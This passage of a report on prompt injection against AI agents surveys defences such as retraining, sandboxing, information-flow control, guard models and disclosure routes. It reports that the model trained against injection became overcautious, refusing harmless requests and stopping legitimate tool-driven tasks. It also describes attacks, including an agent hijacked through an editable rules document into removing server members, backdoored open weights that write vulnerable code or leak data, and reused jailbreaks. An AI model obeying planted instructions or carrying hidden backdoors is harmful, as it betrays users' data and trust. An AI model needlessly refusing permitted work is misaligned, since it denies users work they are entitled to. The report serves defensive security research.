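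The most elaborate attack used an outside document. A researcher persuaded Ash, an agent, to help write rules for its Discord server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added instructions to them. When reminded to check the document, Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

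All three kinds of fault contributed to that case. The model followed instructions in a stranger's document. The software let the agent store a link to text that someone else could change, and nothing rechecked the text when it changed. Ash also had permission to remove members from the server. Without that permission, the hijacked agent could still have sent manipulative messages, but it couldn't have removed anyone.

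The study cannot show that Kimi was less secure than Claude. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures without measuring how often they occurred, and the two groups of agents faced different people and requests. The Claude agents also carried out many instructions from people who were not their owners. When a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied, although they ran on the same model. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's guidance, which does not support sharing an agent among people who may be hostile to one another.

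### Public reports rarely name the model

Public accounts of prompt injection usually name the product but not the underlying model. Willison's list includes Le Chat, the assistant from the French developer Mistral, which has published the weights of many of its models. The list does not specify which model Le Chat was running. Eykholt and colleagues say the GitHub assistant used open models but do not name them. There appears to be no well-documented public incident in which an outsider hijacked a third-party product running on a named open-weight model.

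That gap is weak evidence that such products are safe, because integrators don't have to tell the public which model they use. When the model isn't named, it is also hard to count incidents for any one model or to compare real attacks with the test results.

The weights themselves can be the source of the harm. The Next Web reports that Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep retrained an open-weight model to write code with a hidden security hole. The retraining took ten examples and about an hour, and cost less than £75. David Kaplan of the security firm Origin built a model that secretly sent data out through an email tool, with no planted message for the agent to read. If a company discovered such a model in its product and published only the product's name, other companies that had downloaded the same weights would not know to check them.

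## Can the model's developer fix the flaw, and does the fix reach existing products?

A developer that learns its model follows planted instructions can train the model further and publish new weights. This training works well against familiar attacks but less well against attackers who adapt to it. The new weights also do not change the copies that other companies already run.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

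The basic method trains a model to ignore injected instructions without using real attacks. A developer takes an ordinary task, such as summarising a document, and inserts an unrelated instruction into the document. Using thousands of such examples, the developer trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the insertion.

OpenAI did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in its 2024 work on the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues trained a second language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever it misled the first, and put these injections into web search results. To keep the model following legitimate instructions from lower levels of the hierarchy, they also split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels and trained the model to satisfy every part.

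The baseline was a model that had the same training except for the hierarchy examples. Compared with this baseline, resistance improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the web browser. Explaining the hierarchy in the system prompt, without any training, worked much less well.

General ability barely changed, but the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, such as questions about its system prompt and permitted requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues also trained it never to follow instructions found in a web page or tool result, a simplification they hoped to refine later.

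### SecAlign-70B

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of training to an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They added a separate role for untrusted text to its chat template and released the result as Meta-SecAlign-70B, which the Gray Swan competition listed as SecAlign-70B.

Each training example had a trusted instruction and some material in the untrusted role. The researchers inserted a second instruction, taken at random from another example, into that material. The original Llama generated two responses, one to the trusted task alone and one to the inserted instruction alone. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to make the first response more likely relative to the second.

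An earlier version of the recipe always put the inserted instruction at the end of the material and used answers from an older OpenAI model. With that training, the 70B model was never hijacked on AgentDojo, but it completed only 6.2% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% before. Much of this drop came from the position of the insertions, which taught the model to ignore whichever instruction came last. At the start of an agent's work, that is the user's request. One model trained with insertions at the end returned nothing when a user asked it to read a file and adjust a rent payment.

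Chen and colleagues solved this by moving about half the insertions to the beginning and using the original model's answers. SecAlign-70B was hijacked in 1.9% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 14.7% for Llama. On InjecAgent, another set of simulated tool tasks, the rate fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. Across eight measures of usefulness, the largest loss was 2.7 percentage points, in web navigation.

SecAlign-70B also completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, far more than the original. That gain seems specific to this Llama model, which often repeated its tool calls or failed to make any. When Chen and colleagues applied the same method to three other models, their scores fell by one or two points.

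### RAISED

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against injection sometimes abandoned an ordinary task when the next step came from a tool, a problem that general tests can miss. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. A tool emailed a verification code to an inbox that the agent could read. The original Gemma model fetched the code and changed the password, but the version trained against injection stopped and asked the user for the code.

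The researchers collected seven tasks of this kind for Gemma, including three they designed themselves. A model trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe left four of them unfinished. The examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

RAISED is meant to preserve the model's ability to act on legitimate guidance. The model being protected first generates small simulated environments with working tools, then solves tasks in them. Many of the tasks require acting on something in a tool's output. In separate runs, the same model writes injections for the tool results.

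A copy of the model then trains on 10,000 of the solved tasks, about half of them with injections inserted. At each token, the copy has to match the next-token probabilities that the original model assigned when there was no injection, so it learns to ignore the injection. Training also penalises the copy for departing from the original's behaviour on clean tasks.

Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED on Google's Gemma-4-12B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows their AgentDojo results.

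| Model | Training | Hijacking rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemma | Meta-SecAlign recipe | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemma | RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Nemotron | None | 11.7% | 48.5% | 39.9% |
| Nemotron | Meta-SecAlign recipe | 4.0% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| Nemotron | RAISED | 0.5% | 50.2% | 46.4% |
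| Qwen | None | 5.8% | 88.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen | Meta-SecAlign recipe | 1.9% | 88.7% | 84.2% |
| Qwen | RAISED | 0.9% | 87.3% | 84.1% |

RAISED gave the lowest hijacking rate on all three models, though only narrowly on Gemma. It preserved clearly more of Gemma's ability than the Meta-SecAlign recipe did, but the two methods were about equal on Nemotron and Qwen. Dhouib and colleagues trained with about a tenth of the examples that Meta-SecAlign's full recipe uses, so the comparison is not quite fair to Meta-SecAlign.

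The researchers stopped training early because more of it made Nemotron much worse at programming. Doubling the amount of Meta-SecAlign training lowered the hijacking rate from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also cut the model's score on short programming problems from 64.6% to 13.4%, a loss that hijacking rates alone would not have shown.

### Attackers who adapt

These results all come from fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that used the model's weights to search for text that would make an injection work. On a set of text tasks, it succeeded 47.1% of the time against SecAlign-70B and 98.1% of the time against the original Llama.

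*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks. The researchers trained three protected versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a different method. They then trained a separate attacking model against each protected version and against the unprotected model. Each attacking model practised on SEP, a collection of text tasks whose material contains an extra instruction, and then had ten tries at each of 1,024 new examples.

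| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed attacks, AgentDojo | Fixed attacks, SEP | Trained attacker, SEP | Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 26.7% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign recipe | 5.5% | 28.9% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole responses | 0.7% | 15.0% | 61.2% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 4.7% | 1.3% | 9.0% | 90.7% |

The Meta-SecAlign recipe and SecOPD score almost equally well on AgentDojo. Against the trained attacker, one gave hardly any protection and the other stopped more than nine attacks in ten. The version with the best AgentDojo result still failed on most examples once an attacker had trained against it. A developer therefore couldn't have used the AgentDojo scores to choose the most robust version.

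The 94.0% figure is for the Meta-SecAlign recipe applied to a Qwen model, not for SecAlign-70B. SEP's planted instructions are mostly harmless, such as a request to add a sentence, so the figure does not mean an attacker could make an agent send private files 94% of the time.

SecOPD's own result probably owes a lot to more precise feedback. A model under attack often answers the user's question properly and then obeys the planted instruction as well. If training gives the whole response a single score, the model gets little indication of which part was wrong. SecOPD scores each token separately:

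score = log *p*(token | clean input, original model) − log *p*(token | attacked input, model in training)

The score is positive if the original model would have been more likely to write that token without the injection, and negative if the token became likely only because of the injection. Training then encourages tokens with positive scores and discourages those with negative scores, even when both occur in the same response.

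The average score on seven measures of usefulness stayed at 88.1%. Peng and colleagues also examined 46 mathematics problems that the unprotected model had solved and the SecOPD version had not. In 20 of them, the SecOPD version had switched to an unrelated problem or given a corrupted final answer. The overall mathematics score still rose slightly, so an average can hide odd new failures.

Peng and colleagues think their result challenges the view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. It does weaken that view, but they tested the trained attacker only on text tasks and expect that stronger attacks may break the model. It is still unclear whether RAISED can resist a trained attacker. Dhouib and colleagues tried the same kind of attacker, but in most cases it never succeeded during training and so had nothing to learn from. They sensibly decided not to count this as evidence of robustness.

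### Human attackers and related goals

People broke SecAlign-70B more easily than its benchmark results would imply. Participants in the Gray Swan competition broke it repeatedly, and their successes came faster after somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found approaches that worked and reused them.

The attackers' goals in the competition also differed from those in SecAlign's training. The competition's harmful actions were related to the agent's current task, such as marking an important email as read while sorting the inbox. SecAlign's training used randomly chosen instructions, which usually had nothing to do with the task.

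The near-target tests of October 2026 isolate this difference better. SecAlign-70B was already much weaker on AgentDojo against goals close to the user's request. Gong and colleagues found a larger gap on ten sets of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document. With three tries per task, unrelated instructions succeeded 3.2% of the time, instructions to give an incorrect version of the answer 36.7%, and instructions to give a harmful version 18.4%. On a code-completion task, the success rate was zero for unrelated instructions and 62.6% for instructions to produce incorrect code.

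Nobody had adapted these attacks to SecAlign. All three kinds used the same tasks, positions in the text and number of tries, so the attacker's goal is the most likely explanation for the gap. SecAlign may have learned to reject only instructions that obviously don't belong, rather than any instruction that comes from a document. A developer could include attacks with related goals in the training, and Gong and colleagues have proposed a method for this called LocalAlign.

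A low hijacking rate on a fixed benchmark is good evidence that a model resists the attacks in that benchmark but weak evidence that it resists others, especially if the training examples resemble the test. Before relying on a developer's claim that new weights fix the problem, an integrator would want to see results from tests where the attacker could practise on those weights and where the attacker's goal was close to the user's own task.

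### From new weights to existing products

OpenAI could send its retrained Atlas agent to every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish new weights alongside the old ones. Each integrator or hosting provider has to learn that the new version exists, download it, test it and switch to it.

Integrators have understandable reasons to put off moving to a new version of the model. The new version may respond differently to the system prompt and the tools, so the integrator has to test its product again. An integrator that fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work too. The benefit would go to the product's users, who often don't know which model it runs.

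The delay is hard to measure because developers don't track which versions products run, and public incident reports don't include this information either. Some products presumably keep running old weights long after a better version appears, but there is little basis for estimating how many.

New weights alone may also not be enough. SecAlign-70B is trained to ignore instructions only when they appear in its special role, so it can't protect a product that still pastes emails into the user's message. RAISED seems easier to adopt in this respect, because it trains the model on tool results in the format the model already uses.

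An advantage of public weights is that others besides the developer can make the repair. Peng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published their protected version of Alibaba's Qwen model for anyone to download. For RAISED, recording the original model's predictions took well under an hour on eight parallel workers and about 15 gigabytes of storage per model. That is only part of the work, and the largest models would need considerably more computing resources, but a company that already fine-tunes a mid-sized model could plausibly make the repair.

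A third party's fix doesn't reach products automatically. An integrator that downloads Qwen from Alibaba will not get the Berkeley version unless it looks for it. Defences outside the model can work without new weights, so they are more useful to a company that can't change models quickly.

### When the next version has the same flaw

Upgrading to a newer model doesn't help if the developer left the flaw in place. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak published on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on all their test requests, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They estimate that using it takes about 15 minutes of effort.

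Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards had failed to address a publicly known attack. They add that nobody can patch open weights after release, so a published jailbreak keeps working on them indefinitely. That is true of downloaded copies, but the experiment used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could quickly have retrained the model or added a filter, but the attack still worked.

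The finding is about a jailbreak typed by the user, so it is only indirect evidence about instructions planted in outside text. A developer might neglect jailbreaks and still train its next model to resist injections. Resistance to injection did improve between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

The result gives integrators a reason to keep the attacks that worked on their old model and rerun them on the new one. An old jailbreak that still works could also help an outsider get the model to follow a planted instruction it would otherwise refuse, though Struppek and colleagues did not test whether the jailbreak they studied works when it arrives in a tool result.

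### Derived models

A derived model starts with its parent's weaknesses, and jailbreak tests by Tan and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves many of them in place. The weaknesses that remain probably include a tendency to follow planted instructions, because the usual training examples don't discourage it.

A fix to the parent model does not reach models that other people have already derived from it. The maker of a derived model has to start again from the new weights or train against injection separately. If the maker has lost interest in the project, users of the derived model may never get a fix.

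Training a protected model for another purpose may also weaken its protection. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models scored lower on resistance to hijacking than the models they were trained from, though those tests didn't cover instructions in outside text.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues bears more closely on injection, although they designed it for another purpose. They applied the weight changes from their training to the original Llama at different strengths. The average attack success rate fell gradually as stronger changes brought the model closer to SecAlign-70B. Resistance to injection thus seems to be a matter of degree, and a model made by merging SecAlign with an unprotected Llama would probably lose some of that resistance.

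Fine-tuning could have a similar effect, particularly if the new examples mix instructions and outside material in one message and reward the model for following everything. Few studies seem to have directly tested how well training against injection survives later fine-tuning. The maker of a derived model can check by running the same injection tests before and after the new training. If the maker hasn't published such results, an integrator should not assume that the parent model's protection remains.

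## What can the company that builds the product do?

A company whose product uses an easily hijacked model can make the product safer without waiting for new weights. Limiting what the product can do, whatever the model writes, is the most dependable approach, while relying on a person or another model to notice an attack is the least dependable.

### Fewer permissions

An email assistant that can't write to strangers can't forward private mail to them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting an assistant handle mail only from trusted senders, reach only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients. Each limit weakens one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so no wording in an email can change them. They also make the assistant less useful, since one that writes only to approved recipients can't answer a new customer.

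The company can also withdraw permissions partway through a task. For example, an assistant asked only to summarize email doesn't need to be able to send anything after reading it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, with the tools withdrawn, an injection reveals nothing that the agent's normal work would not also have revealed. The proof assumes that the software withdraws every tool an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and doesn't give any of them back.

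If the company withdraws an agent's sending tool only after the agent has read a stranger's email and then a secret, instructions injected through the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is gone. If the agent already holds private data from earlier work, withdrawing the tool just after it reads the email is still too late.

The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the agent's plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted. It therefore doesn't cover the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call as it goes. It also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that deletes files. Dongol notes that software that blocked every call would also pass the test, so an integrator has to check separately that the product still does its job.

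Permissions are less dependable when a language model can change them. Progent, an open-source tool, restricts an agent's calls from outside the model and can use a language model to update the restrictions. According to the 2026 study *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, Progent's developers attacked this updating step on GPT-4o and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Those rates are low, but a fixed rule can bring them to zero for the actions it forbids.

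### Isolated execution and network limits

After breaking into the GitHub assistant, Eykholt and colleagues recommended that integrators treat any code an agent runs as untrusted. The code should run under an account with few permissions, in an environment that can connect only to approved addresses. A limit on outbound connections would probably have stopped the testers from taking direct control of the assistant's container.

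The environment should also contain nothing worth stealing. Eykholt and colleagues found security certificates and details of internal services in the chatbot-building platform they tested. Files also persisted between sessions, so one customer might have reached another's data. A clean environment for each session would prevent that.

Isolation protects a coding agent better than it protects the email assistant. The assistant has to reach the mail server, which sends a message to an attacker the same way it sends any other message. Network limits can still block less obvious routes, such as a web address that carries private data to an attacker's site.

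### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An assistant that must both read mail from strangers and send messages needs a more selective defence. One approach is to have a model that never sees the mail decide what to do. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside text. When the program runs, a second model with no tools reads that text.

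Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a close relative from Microsoft called FIDES. It chooses its steps one at a time instead of writing the whole program first, but it normally bases those choices on trusted text alone. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a manager:

1. The planning model reads the system prompt and the request, which the software labels as trusted. It calls the tool that reads mail.
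2. The software labels the emails' text as untrusted, because strangers can write it. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a second, "quarantined" model to summarise the contents of the variable. The quarantined model sees the emails but has no tools.
4. The software stores the summary in another variable. The summary comes from untrusted text, so it gets the untrusted label too.
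5. The planning model calls the send tool, with the manager's address from the user's request and the name of the summary variable.
6. Before executing the call, the software checks its labels against a policy. The decision to send and the address both came from trusted text, so it inserts the summary and sends the message.

An instruction to forward the inbox reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything.

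Each label has two parts. One records whether anyone untrusted could have influenced the data, and the other lists who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol.

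The labels support two basic policies. The first permits a consequential call only if trusted text led to it. The second permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents. An integrator can apply either or both. If it applies only the first, the agent can send the summary to a manager who never received the original emails, because the user asked for that.

Some requests depend on what the emails contain, such as "if someone wants a meeting, add it to my calendar". The planning model can read a variable's contents, but everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, so the policy may block the calendar tool. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so an integrator may reasonably let the planning model act on it. A stranger could still cause a false yes and put a bogus meeting in the calendar.

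### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces with GPT-4o. They counted 152 genuine hijackings of an ordinary agent and none of FIDES with its policy checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three hijackings of FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after finding no breach of policy. With the checks off, attacks hijacked FIDES 21 times, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself to stop them all.

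The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The simple average fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered part of the loss, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks on purpose. A better model can't complete those tasks unless the integrator relaxes the policy or a person approves the action.

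A stricter successor, *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), has the planning model write one complete plan for each request. Software checks the plan before any tool runs, and no tool result goes back to the planning model. With GPT-5.4-nano, none of the 949 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of ordinary tasks. With the label checks off, it completed 53.0%, and only four attacks succeeded.

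The fixed plan therefore provided nearly all the protection in this test, while the label checks reduced usefulness by 24 percentage points. The test probably understates the value of the checks, because AgentDojo mostly plants instructions rather than false data. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. If the user later asks the agent to pay it, the agent can follow the plan and still pay the attacker. A product that moves money needs protection against false data as well as planted instructions.

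*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plans have to cover many possibilities, and they averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches. With the small open-weight model UI-TARS-1.5-7B reading the screen, the protected agent solved 29.0% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 24.4% for the unprotected model. It solved only about 22% on the first attempt, so the gain seems to come from the extra tries. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens.

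The planning model affected the results more than the model that read the screen did. The best of the nine planning models were GPT-5 and Grok-4, both closed; three of the nine were open-weight. An integrator that uses only open-weight models may therefore lose more usefulness, though newer open-weight models have probably narrowed the gap. Foerster and colleagues also suggest having a closed model write the plan without seeing private content and an open-weight model read that content locally.

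### What these designs do not stop

A planted instruction can still corrupt the email assistant's summary. The quarantined model might leave out an important message or repeat a stranger's lie, and the manager would receive the faulty summary. The integrator could require the content of outgoing messages to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of outside mail.

Foerster and colleagues found that false information can also steer an agent towards a harmful action that its plan already allows. The protection is weakest when the user makes a broad request such as "deal with my new mail", because the right actions then depend on what strangers wrote.

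The guarantees also depend on correct labels and policies. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, which can give the wrong answer if someone shared the email more widely. Their design also relies on the descriptions of the agent's tools, so it doesn't protect against a supplier that puts instructions in a tool's description. It controls where data goes, but an observer could still work out some information from which tools the agent calls.

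### Human confirmation

When a policy blocks an action, the product can ask the user for approval instead of stopping. How much this helps depends on what the user approves. Dongol compares two versions of an assistant that needs permission to send a reply. In one, the user's approval unlocks the send tool for the next message, so an injected instruction can make the assistant send private data instead of the real reply. In the other, the user approves the exact message, and the software rejects any other.

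Even an exact confirmation request helps only if users read it. The Forum warns that they may click through without thinking, which creates "the illusion of oversight".

Asking people for approval less often may make them pay more attention. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the approvals that agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. Adding labels and asking only when an action broke a policy reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19.

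The researchers' own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES by telling the planning model about the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of outside text. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but a user who misses an instruction planted in the email has approved that too. Kolluri and colleagues measured how often an agent has to ask, but they assumed, rather than tested, that users would spot and reject attacks.

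### Filters and guard models

A filter inspects text going into or out of the model. Some filters are ordinary programs, and others are guard models, which are language models or smaller classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. Filters are easy to add and barely reduce the agent's usefulness when they work, but they can miss attacks.

Simple checks on output can be very effective when the integrator knows exactly what must not leak. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in the application's own code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the attacker was looking for secrets the researchers had planted, and a program can search for a known password much more easily than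 it can recognise every private fact in a mailbox.

Guard models are meant to handle less predictable text, but the evidence for them is weaker. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested filters based on Meta's Llama Guard on two closed models, with malicious instructions planted in tool descriptions. The filters reduced attack success against GPT-4o by only 15.3%, and success against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose. The study attributes these results to the instructions looking like ordinary requirements of the tool. Llama Guard is mainly designed to detect harmful content, so it may be poorly suited to detecting injected instructions.

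Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that detects prompt injections and jailbreaks. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), it scored 0.93 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless text and 0.5 is guessing. After the researchers trained it further on their own examples, it got better at finding attacks hidden in Wikipedia text, but its false alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. The rate on text from other sources stayed at or below 3%. The classifier had apparently learned to flag Wikipedia articles instead of recognising the attacks in them. A company that trains a classifier on its own data should therefore check false alarms separately for each kind of document its product reads.

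Guards also differ in how often they flag harmless text that contains suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several open guard models on such prompts. When a prompt contained three suspicious words, the false alarm rate was 0% for ShieldGemma, 0.9% for Llama Guard 3, 2.7% for Llama Guard 4, 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and 10.6% for Granite. A low rate isn't enough to recommend a guard, since a guard that never flagged anything would have a rate of 0%.

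Anyone can download a public guard model, so attackers can study what it misses and test their text on it before sending anything. Filters are still a useful extra layer because they can catch familiar attacks and alert the integrator to attempts. The Forum recommends combining them with fixed limits rather than relying on detection alone for security.

### Choices for whoever runs the model

A company that hosts an open-weight model also chooses the version, the degree of compression, the chat template, and whether the model reasons before answering.

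CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows how many settings a careful evaluator has to specify. CAISI ran a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. It used the developer's recommended settings, including the system prompt and the maximum amount of thinking. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that compression hadn't noticeably reduced the model's ability.

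That check covered science and mathematics questions, so it provides little evidence about whether compression makes a model easier to hijack. An integrator that compresses a model further, or turns thinking off to save money, can't assume that CAISI's hijacking results still apply. A faulty chat template could do more damage if it let outside text pass as a message from the user.

CAISI also warns that tests run through Z.ai's own service or another company's could give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". A hosting provider may run a different version of the model or add filters, so an integrator that moves from a hosted service to its own servers may lose protections it didn't know it had.

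The company can run prompt injection tests on the exact combination of weights, settings and software that customers will use, and repeat them after any change. If it rents access to the model, it should ask which model version and filters the host uses, and whether the host gives notice before changing either.

### Who is responsible for what?

In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum set out how the parties should divide the work. Its "deployer" corresponds roughly to the integrator.

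| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Anticipate how others will use the model, assess general risks, support safeguards in products, and keep improving resistance to injection |
| Integrator | Isolate the agent, limit its access, check inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour, and keep logs where appropriate |
| Outside websites and services | Detect, where possible, what an agent has authority to do |
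| User | Decide what to use the agent for, and grant or withdraw permissions |

The Forum gives suppliers of tools and harnesses no specific duties, although an integrator may depend heavily on their work. The division of duties is sensible because each party gets tasks it can carry out, but it leaves the most concrete work to integrators, and the Forum represents model developers. Integrators have an even heavier burden with open-weight models, because a developer can't easily support products it doesn't know about.

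Many integrators may not be able to meet that responsibility. Eykholt and colleagues argue that agents can now be attacked in more ways than a typical software developer understands. Developers often respond by giving the model vague safety instructions or leaving the decision to users, who can't judge the risk either. Both products in the IBM tests had serious flaws, even though they were proprietary and had stricter development and review than is usual in open-source projects. A small company would probably struggle more.

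One proposal is for researchers to supply ready-made security components, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a few calls. This seems the most realistic way to help small integrators with isolation, since the same sandbox can serve many products. Ready-made components would help less with permissions and policies, because someone still has to decide whom the email assistant may write to and which mail it may trust, and the right answer differs between customers. Component makers could at least ship strict defaults, so that if an integrator never opens the settings, the assistant does too little rather than too much.

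## Who should be told about a flaw, and what should the report contain?

Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, because no single party can fix everything. If they tell only the model's developer, the product stays exposed until its integrator adopts new weights. If they tell only the integrator, other products built on the same model remain open to the attack.

### Choosing the recipient

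Suppose a researcher sends a planted instruction to their own test mailbox, and the email assistant forwards private messages to an outside address. Three questions help to decide who should know:

1. Does the bare model behave the same way under its developer's recommended settings?
2. Do other products built on the same model behave that way too?
3. Would narrower permissions have prevented the harm?

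To test the bare model, the researcher runs the released weights without any of the integrator's software, using the developer's chat template and settings. A bare model has no mailbox, so the researcher gives it simulated tools that record its calls without carrying them out. The planted text has to arrive as a tool result, as it would in the product. If the researcher pastes it into the user's message instead, the test shows only that the model follows the user's instructions.

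If the bare model makes the harmful call, the researcher should tell its developer. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something another party added or changed, such as the integrator's prompt, a round of fine-tuning, or a hosting provider's compressed version. The researcher can narrow down the cause by restoring one element at a time until the failure returns.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub on five models with simulated tools. The attacks failed against four of the models, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, complied with eight, one of them only partly. Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort incoming issues. Removing hidden comments from the text before the model read it would have stopped every attack, though it would also have removed hidden instructions that projects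 use legitimately.

An integrator using Luna could therefore have protected its product by adding a filter or changing models, and Luna's developer could have trained the model to resist attacks better. The report would have been useful to both. The figure of eight is rough because each model answered each attack only once and the researchers had to approximate the real products' system prompts.

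A developer learns little from a report that only shows a successful injection against its bare model, since people broke every model in the Gray Swan competition. A more useful report identifies a kind of text that works unusually well, gives its success rate, and compares that rate with results on other models. If the same text also works on models from other developers, as many attacks in the competition did, each of those developers should get a report.

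Testing other products can help show whether a flaw lies in the model or in the software around it (the harness). If two unrelated companies' products fail in the same way on the same model, the model is the likely cause, unless both companies took their harness from the same project. In that case, running the harness with a different model can show which is at fault. The researcher should use only accounts and data they own and follow each company's rules. OpenAI (2026), for example, requires tests of the connections between its agents and outside tools to comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

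Narrower permissions would have reduced the harm in almost any serious case, so the integrator should almost always get a report. That doesn't rule out a flaw in the model, which may be just as easy to hijack in a product with wider permissions. If the permissions came from a framework's default settings, the framework's maintainers should also be told.

| What the tests show | Main recipient | Who else to tell |
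|---|---|---|
| The product fails, but the bare model does not | Integrator | The maker of the derived model, if its weights fail on their own |
| The bare model fails under recommended settings | Model developer | The integrator of each product known to be affected |
| The weights resist the attack when run locally, but fail through a hosting provider | Hosting provider | Integrator |
| A fresh installation of an agent framework fails with several models | Framework maintainer | Integrators known to use the framework |
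| Several unrelated products fail, or a recipient is unknown or does not reply | A coordinator | Every affected party the researcher can identify |

A coordinator passes reports between researchers and the affected companies. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, a long-established coordinator, accepts reports about any company's systems.

When both the integrator and the developer need to know, it usually makes sense to tell the integrator first or tell both on the same day. An integrator can switch off a tool within hours, while a developer needs much longer to train and test new weights. Each additional recipient could leak the attack text, so the researcher may want to send some of them only a description at first.

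### One report for several recipients

A researcher who follows this procedure may have to fill in a different form for each recipient. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC. They also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, and found five problems:

- **Finding a channel.** Many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed or which applied to their flaw. It was also often unclear what would happen to a report. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
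- **Knowing what it accepts.** Some systems take only security vulnerabilities, and others take only incidents that have already caused harm. Google recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its reward programme. The systems also classify harms differently.
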